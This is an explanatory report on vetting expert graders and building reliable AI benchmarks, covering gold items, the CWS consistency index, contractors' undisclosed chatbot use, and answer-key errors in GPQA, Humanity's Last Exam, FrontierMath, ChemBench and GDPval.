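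Forum AI is right to treat grading as a separate skill. An excellent doctor may grade badly if she gives full marks to any answer that reaches her own diagnosis, however poor the reasoning. But the company has validated its method on news reporting, not medicine, and only a physician can recognise disciplined medical reasoning. A non-specialist who tried to judge a candidate's reasoning in an interview would probably reward confidence instead.

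A non-specialist can run a structured interview if an established physician writes the questions and the scoring guide. Structured interviews predict job performance about as well as any method. One question could present ten short cases, two of which clearly belong to another specialty, and ask which the candidate would decline to grade. The interviewer only has to note whether the candidate declines those two. Another question could ask about a time when a test result or a colleague proved the candidate wrong, with points for naming a specific case, the evidence, and what the candidate did differently afterwards.

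### The paid trial and the gold items

In the trial, the candidate does the job on a small scale. A physician might write one case with its answer key and then grade 30 answers to other cases. She should get her normal rate for this, because an unpaid trial puts off busy clinicians, who least need the extra work. However, AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* found that Outlier, a platform for AI training work, warned in job advertisements that rates could be lower during onboarding, or even zero.

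The evaluator removes the names from the written cases and puts them all in the same format before the two established physicians see them. She also adds a case by an experienced author and one with deliberate errors. Each physician grades alone. If they don't rank the flawed case near the bottom, there is a problem with the task or the choice of physicians.

The candidate grades 30 gold items, which are answers whose correct grade is already settled. The best ones come from real cases in which a biopsy, scan or later event settled the question. Where no such evidence exists, the grade can come from several physicians who graded separately and agreed, though they may all be wrong.

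A handful of gold items is too few to separate good graders from poor ones. Suppose a good grader matches the settled grade 90% of the time and a poor one 70%. With ten items and a pass mark of eight, the good grader passes 93% of the time and the poor one 38%. With 30 items and a pass mark of 25, the good grader still passes 93% of the time, but the poor one only 8%.

After hiring graders, the evaluator mixes more gold items into their ordinary work without identifying them, because someone who graded carefully in the trial may become careless by the third month. When several otherwise reliable graders miss the same item, she should ask the established physicians to recheck it, because the settled grade may be wrong.

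### Measuring a grader without an answer key

For some work nobody has settled grades. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, measures graders from their own marks alone. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, explain that it combines two things a good judge must do, which are to respond differently to different cases and similarly to the same case when it comes up again:

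CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

If a grader marks each of *n* answers twice, her discrimination is the mean square between answers. This is the sum of the squared differences between her average mark for each answer and her overall average, multiplied by 2 and divided by *n* − 1. Her inconsistency is the mean square between repeats, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two marks for each answer, divided by 2*n*.

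In the invented example below, three physicians score four answers out of ten, then score them again two weeks later without being told they are repeats.

| Answer | Dr Osei | Dr Lind | Dr Marsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct and complete | 9, 8 | 8, 5 | 1, 2 |
| B: fairly short, with one omission | 6, 7 | 5, 7 | 4, 3 |
| C: long, with several errors | 4, 3 | 6, 4 | 6, 7 |
| D: very long, with a dangerous dose | 1, 2 | 3, 6 | 9, 8 |
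| Discrimination | 19.3 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| Inconsistency | 0.5 | 3.25 | 0.5 |
| **CWS** | **38.7** | **0.5** | **38.7** |

Dr Osei's averages for the four answers are 8.5, 6.5, 3.5 and 1.5, and her overall average is 5. The squared differences from that overall average add up to 29, so her discrimination is 2 × 29 ÷ 3 = 19.3. Her two marks for each answer differ by one point, so her inconsistency is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. Dr Lind's marks vary more between repeats than between answers, and his index of 0.5 is no better than random marking would typically produce.

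Dr Marsh gives high marks to long answers. He ranks the dangerous answer first and the correct one last, but he does so consistently and gets exactly the same CWS index as Dr Osei. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that the index can go wrong when a judge consistently responds to an irrelevant feature, and they call a high CWS necessary but not sufficient for good performance.

People can produce this pattern on purpose. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor who either chose between models' answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. Random choices would give a low CWS, but reversing the order every time would give a very high one. Gold items would expose both the random choices and the reversed rankings.

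Weiss and colleagues tested the CWS index on tasks with known answers. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target. CWS rankings correlated with accuracy rankings at 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. Comparing each person with the group's average response worked better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. An evaluator with several competent graders should therefore also look at how closely each grader agrees with the group.

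The evidence from professional work is more indirect. One study that Weiss and colleagues cite found that ergonomists with specialised training had a higher CWS than other professionals when they judged patients' risk of arm disorders. For a fair comparison, candidates have to grade the same answers, because answers with obvious differences are easy to tell apart. Four answers are enough to show the arithmetic, but a real check needs more, and it needs a long enough gap between the two rounds of grading for graders to forget their first marks.

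### Whether experts add anything to an algorithm

Even a consistent and accurate expert may add nothing beyond what software could get from the same records. Comparing the expert's accuracy with the software's doesn't show whether the expert adds anything, because a physician may make more mistakes than a formula and still know something it leaves out, such as the patient's use of blood thinners.

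*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for this. It requires the recorded facts (*X*), the expert's prediction (*P*) and the outcome (*Y*) for each past case. It tests the hypothesis that *P* and *Y* are independent given *X*, meaning that the expert's prediction adds no information about the outcome beyond the recorded facts. The test has four steps.

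1. Pair up cases with the same recorded facts, or with facts as similar as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap the expert's two predictions if it lands heads.
3. Count the errors in the resulting predictions.
4. Repeat this many times, and work out how often the swapped predictions do as well as the real ones.

If an expert uses nothing beyond the recorded facts, swapping her predictions between two patients with identical records should improve her accuracy as often as it reduces it. If her real predictions are more accurate than nearly all the swapped versions, she must have used information that the records lack.

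Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding at three hospitals. The recorded facts were the nine inputs, including blood pressure and haemoglobin, to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. The researchers treated a physician's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days or return to hospital after discharge.

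The physicians admitted 86% of the patients, and 55% of their decisions were right. A simple rule of admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and admitted 98% of the patients who needed a bed, compared with 99% for the physicians. By that comparison, the rule looks slightly better.

The swaps, however, showed that the physicians were using something outside the score. In 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, most swaps changed nothing, but 42 made the decisions worse and only two made them better. Without extra knowledge, the two numbers should have been about equal. With only 100 pairs, the numbers were five and one, which could easily be chance, so the test needs a lot of cases.

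It also has a limit for anyone hiring graders. A physician who reads the same file as the algorithm has no private information, so the test would not detect her skill, however well she interpreted the file. Alur and colleagues mention a variant that avoids this problem by using the algorithm's own prediction as *X*. An evaluator could then pair patients to whom a model gave the same risk and see whether the physician can tell them apart. A hospital with years of outcomes could do this, but most people who need five graders could not. Even a hospital would need to be careful, because admitting a patient can itself change the outcome.

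### Experts who submit a model's work

If a physician lets a chatbot write the answer key, the chatbot's mistakes are counted as correct, and any model that makes the same mistakes scores higher. Cox reported in September 2026 that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI in their work, and one said it happened "all the time". Mercor told him that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes contractors once it confirms they have done it.

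HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises *New Scientist* interviews with people who train AI models. One said that only careless people get caught using AI, because anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the usual signs. Another used AI against the rules and was later promoted to a job catching others who did. A third first used a chatbot to check her work for mistakes, and now uses one to help create scenarios and another to help with the accompanying files. These anonymous accounts don't show how common such AI use is among hired experts.

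Better figures exist for people who answer online surveys. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk in summer 2025. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. The gap shows how much the source of recruits can matter, but these participants earned $1.25 each, so neither figure is an estimate for physicians.

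To detect AI use, Xu and Malkin mainly flagged people who copied a survey question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. Human raters mostly agreed with these flags but missed 11 of the people who were flagged this way or who admitted using AI. Nobody on Prolific admitted it, although the survey promised that the answer would not affect payment. Speed was a poor clue, since suspected users took a median of about ten minutes and the others about six, and that difference could be chance. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, so all these comparisons are based on suspected use.

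Contractors who check others' work for OpenAI also look for very fast completion, repetitive wording and typical AI punctuation. An internal document that Cox obtained tells them to judge the overall pattern, never to reveal what made them suspicious, and not to use AI detection software, which it considers unreliable. Secrecy about the clues makes sense. In an experiment in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers were warned that a detector would check their text. Judges who compared their pieces with those of unwarned writers picked the warned writer as the human 54% of the time.

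Even a fairly good AI detector can flag more honest people than dishonest ones. Suppose 20 of 200 submissions contain a chatbot's work, and a detector catches 80% of those but flags 10% of the honest ones. It would then flag 16 dishonest submissions and 18 honest ones. Researchers often act on suspicion anyway. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect data from people online. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 56.8% excluded the suspect answers and 38.6% rejected the submissions.

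Experts also have a reason not to disclose their AI use. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites research from 2025 in which people trusted others less for disclosing that they had used AI. In a Springer Nature survey cited in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), researchers said they had not disclosed around half of their AI use in academic writing. A contract should therefore list the AI uses it permits, such as correcting spelling, and promise that nobody will lose pay for reporting AI use. It should forbid using AI to draft answer keys or choose grades.

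The evaluator can have people write in a shared document that keeps its edit history, if they agree beforehand. She can also include gold items on which popular chatbots give the same wrong answer. One match may be an honest mistake, but if a physician makes the same unusual error as a chatbot on four items out of five, the evaluator has reason to ask for an explanation. Xu and Malkin found a similar pattern when they asked people who they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, most often Alan Turing, while only one of the other participants did.

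A short call after the trial is probably the most useful check. The candidate explains two of her decisions and says what she would do if one fact changed, for example if the patient were pregnant. An established physician then judges the recording.

### Paying by the hour or by the item

For specialist work, paying by the hour is usually safer than paying by the item. Hourly pay does reward slowness, but hard cases take much longer than easy ones, and experts paid by the item would lose money by stopping to think about them. Patwardhan and colleagues report that graders needed over an hour on average for each comparison of finished work. In the set OpenAI published, the tasks themselves took professionals from half an hour to 100 hours.

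The evaluator can use the trial to estimate a normal time and ask about submissions far outside it. A hard time limit is riskier. Bianet describes a communications specialist whose client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over. A grader under that pressure has an incentive to skim an answer or give it to a chatbot. Paying per item works better for short, uniform judgments, such as whether a letter includes the patient's allergies, as long as the rate covers the time careful graders take.

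### A hiring scorecard for a physician

This scorecard is for vetting a primary care physician who will write cases and grade answers. A non-physician can apply it once two established physicians have prepared the interview guide and gold items and have graded the repeated answers twice. A candidate must meet every stated minimum and score at least 75 points out of 100. The weights are a matter of judgment. The written case and gold items get 60 points because they most resemble the job.

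| Check | What the non-physician does | Minimum or points |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Looks up the number in the regulator's register and checks photo identification on a video call | Current licence with no restrictions |
| Experience | Confirms it through the employer's main telephone line | Four years in primary care, with patients seen in the past year |
| Conflicts of interest | Gets a signed statement about payments, shares and ties to other graders | No financial interest in a model under test |
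| Structured interview | Asks four fixed questions and scores each from 0 to 5 with the physicians' guide | 0–20 points |
| Written case | Removes the name, sends the case to both physicians and averages their marks | 0–30 points |
| Gold items | Counts how many of 30 grades fall within one mark of the settled grade | 1 point each, minimum 25 |
| Severe errors | Counts how many of the five dangerous answers among the gold items the candidate passed as safe | No more than one |
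| Consistency | Has the candidate grade 15 answers again two weeks later and calculates the CWS | 10 points if it is at least as high as the lower of the two physicians' results, 5 if at least half as high, otherwise 0 |
| Follow-up call | Records the candidate explaining two decisions and responding to a changed fact, and one of the physicians scores it | 0–10 points |

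## Writing chemistry questions whose answers can be trusted

A set of short questions with fixed answers is the simplest test to commission from experts. Suppose an organiser who knows no chemistry wants to find out whether a model has the knowledge of a chemist with a PhD. She can mark the test by comparing each answer with the key, but she can't tell whether the key is right.

A question might ask how many stereoisomers 2,3-dichlorobutane has. Stereoisomers are versions of a molecule that differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space. The right answer is 3. Two of the carbon atoms can each take two arrangements, which makes four combinations, but the molecule is symmetrical, so two of the four are identical. A hurried author might overlook the symmetry and put 4 in the key, and a model that answered 3 would lose the point. The keys to harder, PhD-level questions can be wrong in the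 same way.

### The five steps behind GPQA

David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA, published in 2023, to give outsiders some reason to trust the answer key. Its main set has 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Contractors who had a PhD or were working towards one wrote and checked the questions in five steps.

First, an expert wrote a question with a right answer, three wrong ones and an explanation. At this point, an organiser knows only that one chemist believes the marked answer is correct.

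Next, a second expert in the same field answered the question, and only then read the author's explanation and commented on it. A chemist who sees the author's answer first may accept it, so an answer given without seeing it is much better evidence. The organiser can estimate how strong that evidence is with the method Goldman used for agreement among experts. Suppose, for illustration, that the second expert picks the author's answer 70% of the time when it is right and 10% of the time when it is wrong. A match then multiplies the odds that the author's answer is right by 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7, and a mismatch multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or one third.

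| Experts' answers | Chance that the key is right |
|---|---|
| Nobody has checked yet | 90% |
| One expert, who matches the key | 98% |
| Two experts, both match | 99.8% |
| Two experts, one matches | 95% |
| Two experts, neither matches | 50% |

These figures assume that the experts don't tend to make the same mistake as the author. They might on the stereoisomer question, because any chemist in a hurry may be tempted to multiply two by two. If experts chose the keyed answer half the time when it was wrong, two matches would raise the organiser's confidence only from 90% to about 95%.

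In the third step, the writer revised the question in response to the comments. An organiser can't tell whether the revision removed an error or added one, and the second expert had answered the old wording. GPQA therefore had a fourth step, in which another expert answered the revised version.

Finally, three skilled people from other fields tried each question. They could use the whole web, but not AI assistants, and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. They got 34% right; guessing would have given 25%. The organiser can conclude that the questions require more than a search engine and a general scientific education, and that the wording of the options rarely gives the answer away. The low score doesn't show whether the answer key is correct, because people from other fields will also "fail" a question whose key is wrong.

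The experts scored 65%, or 74% leaving out clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. That still leaves about a quarter of answers where an expert disagreed with the key and the disagreement went unexplained. Some of those experts were probably working outside their own branch, and an organic chemist may be unable to answer a sound question about quantum chemistry. Even so, the organiser has weaker grounds for trusting the key when an expert's disagreement is unexplained. GPQA also includes a stricter set of 198 questions, called Diamond, which broadly required both experts to be right and most of the non-experts to be wrong. Leading models now score above 90% on it.

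GPQA also paid question writers a bonus when the experts answered correctly and another when the non-experts failed. A writer with a wrong answer key would tend to lose the first bonus, so writers had a financial reason to check their answers.

### The audit of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes another well-known test, whose question writers had a different incentive. They competed for a share of $500,000 in prizes, and a question reached human reviewers only if leading models had failed it. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised the exam, which has 2,500 questions in many subjects. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which produced questions that the models failed. The reviewers were experts, but they did not have to verify a writer's full explanation if that would take more than five minutes.

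FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam when it tested its agents on it. It then audited the chemistry and biology questions that had no images, 321 in total according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. Peer-reviewed literature directly conflicted with the official answer to 29% of them (±3.7 points), according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), a forum post that quotes FutureHouse's findings. The literature supported about half of the official answers, and around 20% depended on interpretation.

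One of the disputed questions asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever existed, that it is predicted to be a solid, and that some chemists doubt it is noble because it would be very reactive. Published tables of the noble gases on Earth also omit it. A chemist who knew all of this could still get the question wrong, because it depends on a trick of definition.

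Another question asked how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after someone punctures it in a sterile environment. The answer key gave one hour. FutureHouse read the pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials, not ampules, and an independent expert agreed that the contents of an ampule should be used immediately. The auditors also found a slide presentation that could lead a reader to the one-hour answer.

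The case against a third key, which stated that adult snakeflies feed on nectar, is weaker because FutureHouse failed to find a good source for the claim, rather than finding one that contradicted it. FutureHouse also conceded that the work the author had relied on might exist. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* nevertheless reported the whole 29% as incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse had an interest in the result, since it could blame faulty keys for wrong answers by its own agents. Independent specialists took part in the audit, which makes this less worrying, but 29% is better read as the share of keys in serious dispute than as the share that are wrong.

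The organisers responded by running their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which they consider closer to FutureHouse's method. For the whole exam they give 15.4%. They add that such disagreement is normal in expert-level tests and that physicians often disagree about complex health topics. That is a poor defence, because a question whose answer experts can't agree on doesn't belong in a test with a fixed key, and the exam's reviewers had been told to accept only questions with one objectively correct answer.

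However, the organisers are right that the flagging rule matters. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 questions, 100 have bad answer keys, and three reviewers check each question. Each reviewer spots a bad key 70% of the time and wrongly objects to a good one 10% of the time. If one objection is enough to flag a question, the reviewers flag 97 bad keys but also 244 good ones, for an apparent error rate of 34%. If two must object, they flag 78 bad keys and 25 good ones, and the apparent rate is close to the true 10%. One objection is a sensible reason to recheck a question, but requiring a majority gives a better estimate of how many keys are bad.

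### Why questions that models fail have more bad keys

FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to defeat models. The arithmetic supports this explanation, even if every author was careful and honest.

Suppose an organiser has 1,000 candidate questions, and 5% of them have a wrong answer key. A model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly, and the organiser keeps only the questions where the model's answer doesn't match the key.

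- Of the 950 sound questions, the model fails 10%, so the organiser keeps 95.
- Of the 50 questions with bad keys, the model's answer matches the key on none, so she keeps all 50.

The finished test has 145 questions, and 50 of them, or 34%, have bad keys. The authors were wrong only one time in twenty, but the filter removed most of the sound questions and none of the bad ones. If *b* is the share of bad keys among the candidates and *a* is the model's accuracy on sound questions, then

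share of bad keys in the finished test = *b* ÷ (*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *a*))

The problem gets worse as models improve, because a better model leaves fewer sound questions for the test.

| Model's accuracy on sound questions | Bad keys in the finished test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |
| 99% | 84% |

In practice, a model will sometimes make the same mistake as the question's author. If it did so for 10 of the 50, the organiser would keep 40 bad questions and their share would fall to 30%. Requiring several models to fail raises the share again, but by less than if their mistakes were independent, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

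Filtering by experts has the opposite effect. Suppose the organiser keeps a candidate question only if two experts, working without the key, both give the keyed answer. At the same rates as before, 70% for sound questions and 10% for bad ones, she keeps 49% of the sound questions, about 466, and 1% of the bad ones, so the test probably contains no more than one bad key. If the experts tended to share the author's mistakes and each gave the keyed answer to half of the bad questions, about 12 bad keys would remain, or under 3% of the test.

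She can also use both filters. If two experts answer the 145 questions that the model failed, she would expect to keep about 47 sound questions, with about a 40% chance that at least one question with a wrong answer key also remained. The real number of sound questions would be lower, because questions that a model gets wrong are often hard for chemists too. She would pay for up to 290 more expert answers to get fewer than 50 questions, but without those answers she could not tell a model's mistakes from the question writers' mistakes.

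### The highest score a perfect chemist could get

Bad keys limit how high an honest score can go. Let *e* be the share of bad keys in the finished test, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and *m* the share of bad keys that its answers happen to match. Then

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *m*

A perfect chemist answers every sound question correctly, so *a* is 1. She never gives a wrong answer, so *m* is 0, and her score is 1 − *e*. In the example with 145 questions, she would get 66%. If 29% of the keys in a chemistry test were wrong, she would get 71%, and if 18% were wrong, she would get 82%. Someone who saw only her score would underestimate her knowledge of chemistry.

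The ceiling is slightly higher if some faulty questions have no right answer, because a perfect chemist would have to guess on those. With four options, she would match the answer key on about a quarter of them.

Bad keys also shrink the measured differences between models. If 29% of keys are bad and neither model matches any of them, a 10-point difference on the sound questions becomes a 7-point difference overall. Bad keys can even reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers every question correctly and therefore scores 71%. Another gets 90% of the sound questions right but also matches the wrong key on half of the faulty ones, perhaps because it learned from the same mistaken websites as the question writer. The weaker model then scores 78% (0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.5).

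A score above the ceiling therefore suggests that either the estimate of wrong answer keys was too high or the model has learned those wrong answers, possibly because the test was in its training data.

To estimate the ceiling, an organiser can draw 100 questions at random from the whole test and have two chemists who did not write them answer each one without seeing the key. The chemists then settle any disagreements from the evidence. If they find 8 bad keys, the true share of bad keys is probably between 4% and 15%, and the ceiling between 85% and 96%. If they find none, the share is probably below 3%. Sampling only questions that models failed would overstate the share, for the reason above.

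### What happened when people corrected the keys

After its audit, FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that people and AI tools had validated. The exam's organisers started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating. In the largest correction, a team from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, checked all 2,500 questions (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *HLE-Verified*).

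Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and explanation. Several models then tried each question eight times, and the company's own experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. For those that seemed repairable, two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections and another group of experts settled on the final versions, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 are kept separate because the reviewers could not tell whether they were sound.

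Many of the 1,832 revisions corrected only an explanation, which doesn't affect the score, so fewer than 1,832 answers were bad. Scores rose by about 8 to 12 points on the whole text-only exam and by 30 to 40 on the questions whose wording or answer was revised. If all of the overall gain came from those questions, they make up about a quarter of the text-only exam. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 10 points on the whole exam and 38 on those questions, and 10 ÷ 38 is 26%.

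The corrections hardly changed the ranking of the seven models in the results table, but some gaps shrank. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 5.1 points behind Qwen3-Max-Thinking on the original exam and 1.8 behind on the corrected one.

Among the chemistry questions that did not pass review unchanged, reviewers accepted 67% of the answers but found 70% of the explanations invalid. An author can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so a faulty explanation is a reason to recheck the answer but does not prove it wrong. Notation was the most common wording fault in the revised questions, which matters because a misplaced charge or subscript can turn one substance into another.

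One repaired question asked about three copies of a protein with lipids (fatty molecules) attached. The original gave the wrong molecular masses, so no combination of proteins and lipids could add up to the stated total. In the corrected version, three proteins at 32,350 daltons (the unit of molecular mass) and three lipids at 1,501 add up to 101,553. Only a specialist could supply the right masses, but a non-specialist with a calculator could have found the error.

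Alibaba's correction has a weakness that any similar project will share. Its reviewers saw where models disagreed with the key, so they were more likely to find errors that had lowered the models' scores than errors the models had also made. Some of the rise in scores may come from this bias, and the company had an interest in higher scores because it tested its own models too. Using outside specialists reduces the risk. A better check would also include a random sample of questions where the models' answers matched the key.

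Mathematics should be easier to check than chemistry, since a proof doesn't depend on the purity of a reagent, but even there a careful team missed many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a secondary account, reports that earlier human reviews had found faults in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow.

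The corrected version came out on 12 June 2026. It corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), so the update addressed errors in 42% of the set. The hardest tier, which consists of research-level problems, did only slightly better than the others. The update corrected 12 of its 50 problems and removed 7, a total of 38%, compared with 43% in the other tiers.

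Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors small but critical, and reports that all scores rose while the models' rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, scored 88% on the corrected top tier. If right answers to all 19 faulty problems in the original tier had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62%.

In both exams, correcting the answer keys changed the models' scores far more than their ranking. Someone choosing between two models might have made the same choice with the faulty keys, but anyone who wanted to know how close a model was to expert level would have been badly misled. Outsiders more often read such scores for that second purpose.

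### ChemBench and other chemistry tests

Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) presented ChemBench, a chemistry test with more than 2,700 questions and answers, in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities of large language models against the expertise of chemists*. To compare models with people, they asked 19 chemists to answer a selection of the questions and let them use tools such as web search for some. The best models outscored the best chemist on average, although models still struggled with some basic tasks and were overconfident.

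Nineteen chemists are enough to show that professionals find the questions hard, but they are a small sample. The comparison also favours models, because the test covers the whole field and each chemist has to answer questions outside her own branch. A company that needs a polymer chemist should compare the model's results on the polymer questions with those of people who work on polymers.

If most of the chemists independently give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, the organiser has a strong reason to have the question rechecked. GPQA used its experts this way as part of writing the questions.

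*ChemLLM* (2024) introduced a language model for chemistry and a different test that is also called ChemBench, which has 4,100 multiple-choice questions about molecules and reactions. The questions cover the same nine tasks as the data assembled for the model, so a high score is weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar work. Anyone who reads that a model beat human chemists "on ChemBench" needs to check which of the two tests it took.

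*ChemLLM* gives a good reason for using fixed answers. Many earlier chemistry tests scored a model by how closely the wording of its answer resembled a reference text, so an answer with a factual error could score higher than a correct one written in a less similar style. For example, if the reference text reads "do not heat above 60 °C", an answer that changes only the number, to 90, still shares nearly all of the reference's words.

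A correct numerical answer may not match the key exactly. A chemist may calculate a pH of 4.75 where the key has 4.76 because she took a constant from a different reference table. *ChemPro* (Baranwal and Vyas, 2026) therefore scored numerical questions both by exact match and with a tolerance. An expert should set the tolerance before any model takes the test, since a difference of 0.01 is trivial in most pH calculations but could matter a lot in a precise measurement of mass.

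*ChemPro* tests 40 open-source models on four sections of increasing difficulty. It counts another test as harder if models score lower on it on average. But a low average can also come from errors in the answer key. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, became easier by this measure when Alibaba corrected its answers. Results from human chemists help to show whether the questions or the key caused the low scores. If specialists do well on questions that models fail, the key is probably sound and the questions are hard for models. If specialists fail them too, someone should check the key.

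Software can produce some answer keys without relying on anyone's judgment. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) uses this method for questions that include counting the rings in a molecule or finding the shortest path between two of its atoms. A program can calculate the answers from the molecule's structure and generate new questions when the old ones become public. A bug could still produce the same error in hundreds of keys, so a chemist should work through some questions of each type by hand. The method also favours questions that a program can answer, which test only a small part of what a chemist knows.

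### What written questions leave out of laboratory work

Even with a perfect answer key, written questions test only the two lower levels of Miller's pyramid, knowing facts and knowing how to use them. If a question asks for a reagent that converts an ester into an alcohol, a model can earn the mark by naming lithium aluminium hydride without having the practical skills to use it. A chemist who uses it has to keep everything dry, because it reacts violently with water and releases flammable hydrogen. She also has to add it slowly, watch the temperature, destroy the excess carefully, and separate her product from a sludge of aluminium salts.

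Much of a chemist's work in the lab is noticing things that nobody has written down, such as a mixture turning brown when it should stay yellow, or a solid sitting at the bottom of the flask when it should have dissolved. In a written question, as in a medical exam, the author has already picked out the relevant observations.

Scale is another example. If a chemist makes a vessel ten times as wide and ten times as tall, it holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times as much surface. A reaction that gives off heat throughout the liquid produces 1,000 times as much heat, so each square centimetre of wall has to carry away ten times as much. A procedure that is safe in a small flask can therefore boil over or explode in a large tank. A model that can explain this may still leave it out when it writes a recipe for a larger quantity.

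Better questions can cover some of this. The organiser can ask chemists for some sound procedures and some with one dangerous step, then have the model find the dangerous ones. The organiser could also give the model measurements from a failed reaction whose cause was established by a later experiment, and ask what went wrong.

Chemists can also write questions about experiments they have run but not published. Suppose a laboratory has tried 40 reactions, half of which worked, and the model has to predict which ones. The answer key is a record of what happened, and a second laboratory can repeat a few of the reactions to confirm it. A model that guessed would get about 20 right and would have less than a 1% chance of getting 30 or more. The model's results give the organiser the kind of track record that Goldman valued.

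A good score on such questions would show that a model can predict reactions, but not whether a person following its instructions would get the product. That has to be tested with people in a laboratory, so researchers have also run a trial with novices.

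## Building a work-sample test for a consultant

A management consultant mostly produces reports, spreadsheets and presentations that help a client make a decision. Two good consultants may give the same client different advice, so an evaluator can't mark a model's advice against an answer key. She can instead ask experienced consultants whether they prefer the model's work or a professional's. Or she can have them write a rubric for each task, listing what good work must contain.

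### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) compares models with professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total wages, leaving out any in which less than 60% of the work is digital. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses and financial analysts but not management consultants, so for testing a consultant, GDPval's design is more useful than its scores.

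Professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable a professional produced for it, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. At least three people reviewed each task, and the average was five. A generalist first checked that the task met the project's requirements. Someone from the occupation then judged whether it was realistic and whether a colleague could complete it with the information provided, and another expert helped the writer revise it.

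OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and based its results on them. Graders from the relevant occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each model did every task three times, and three graders compared each version with the professional's, making nearly 2,000 comparisons per model. Graders could sometimes guess from the style which model had done the work, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

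The best model in 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The paper also says that models matched or beat the professionals in "just over half the tasks", and doesn't explain the difference. Among OpenAI's own models, the share of wins rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

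The GDPval tasks are still in use. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 needed 60. According to LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA*, the company ranks models on these tasks by Elo, a rating system from chess that estimates how often one model would beat another. A model could have the highest rating and still do worse work than a professional, so these rankings can't be used to update the 47.6% figure.

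### What a win or a loss means

Graders' preferences depend partly on presentation. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, so the researchers wrote a longer prompt that told it to check its work, especially the layout, before submitting it. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, although the new prompt added no knowledge of the occupations. Clients care about layout, but an evaluator who wants to know whether the analysis is sound should ask graders about it separately.

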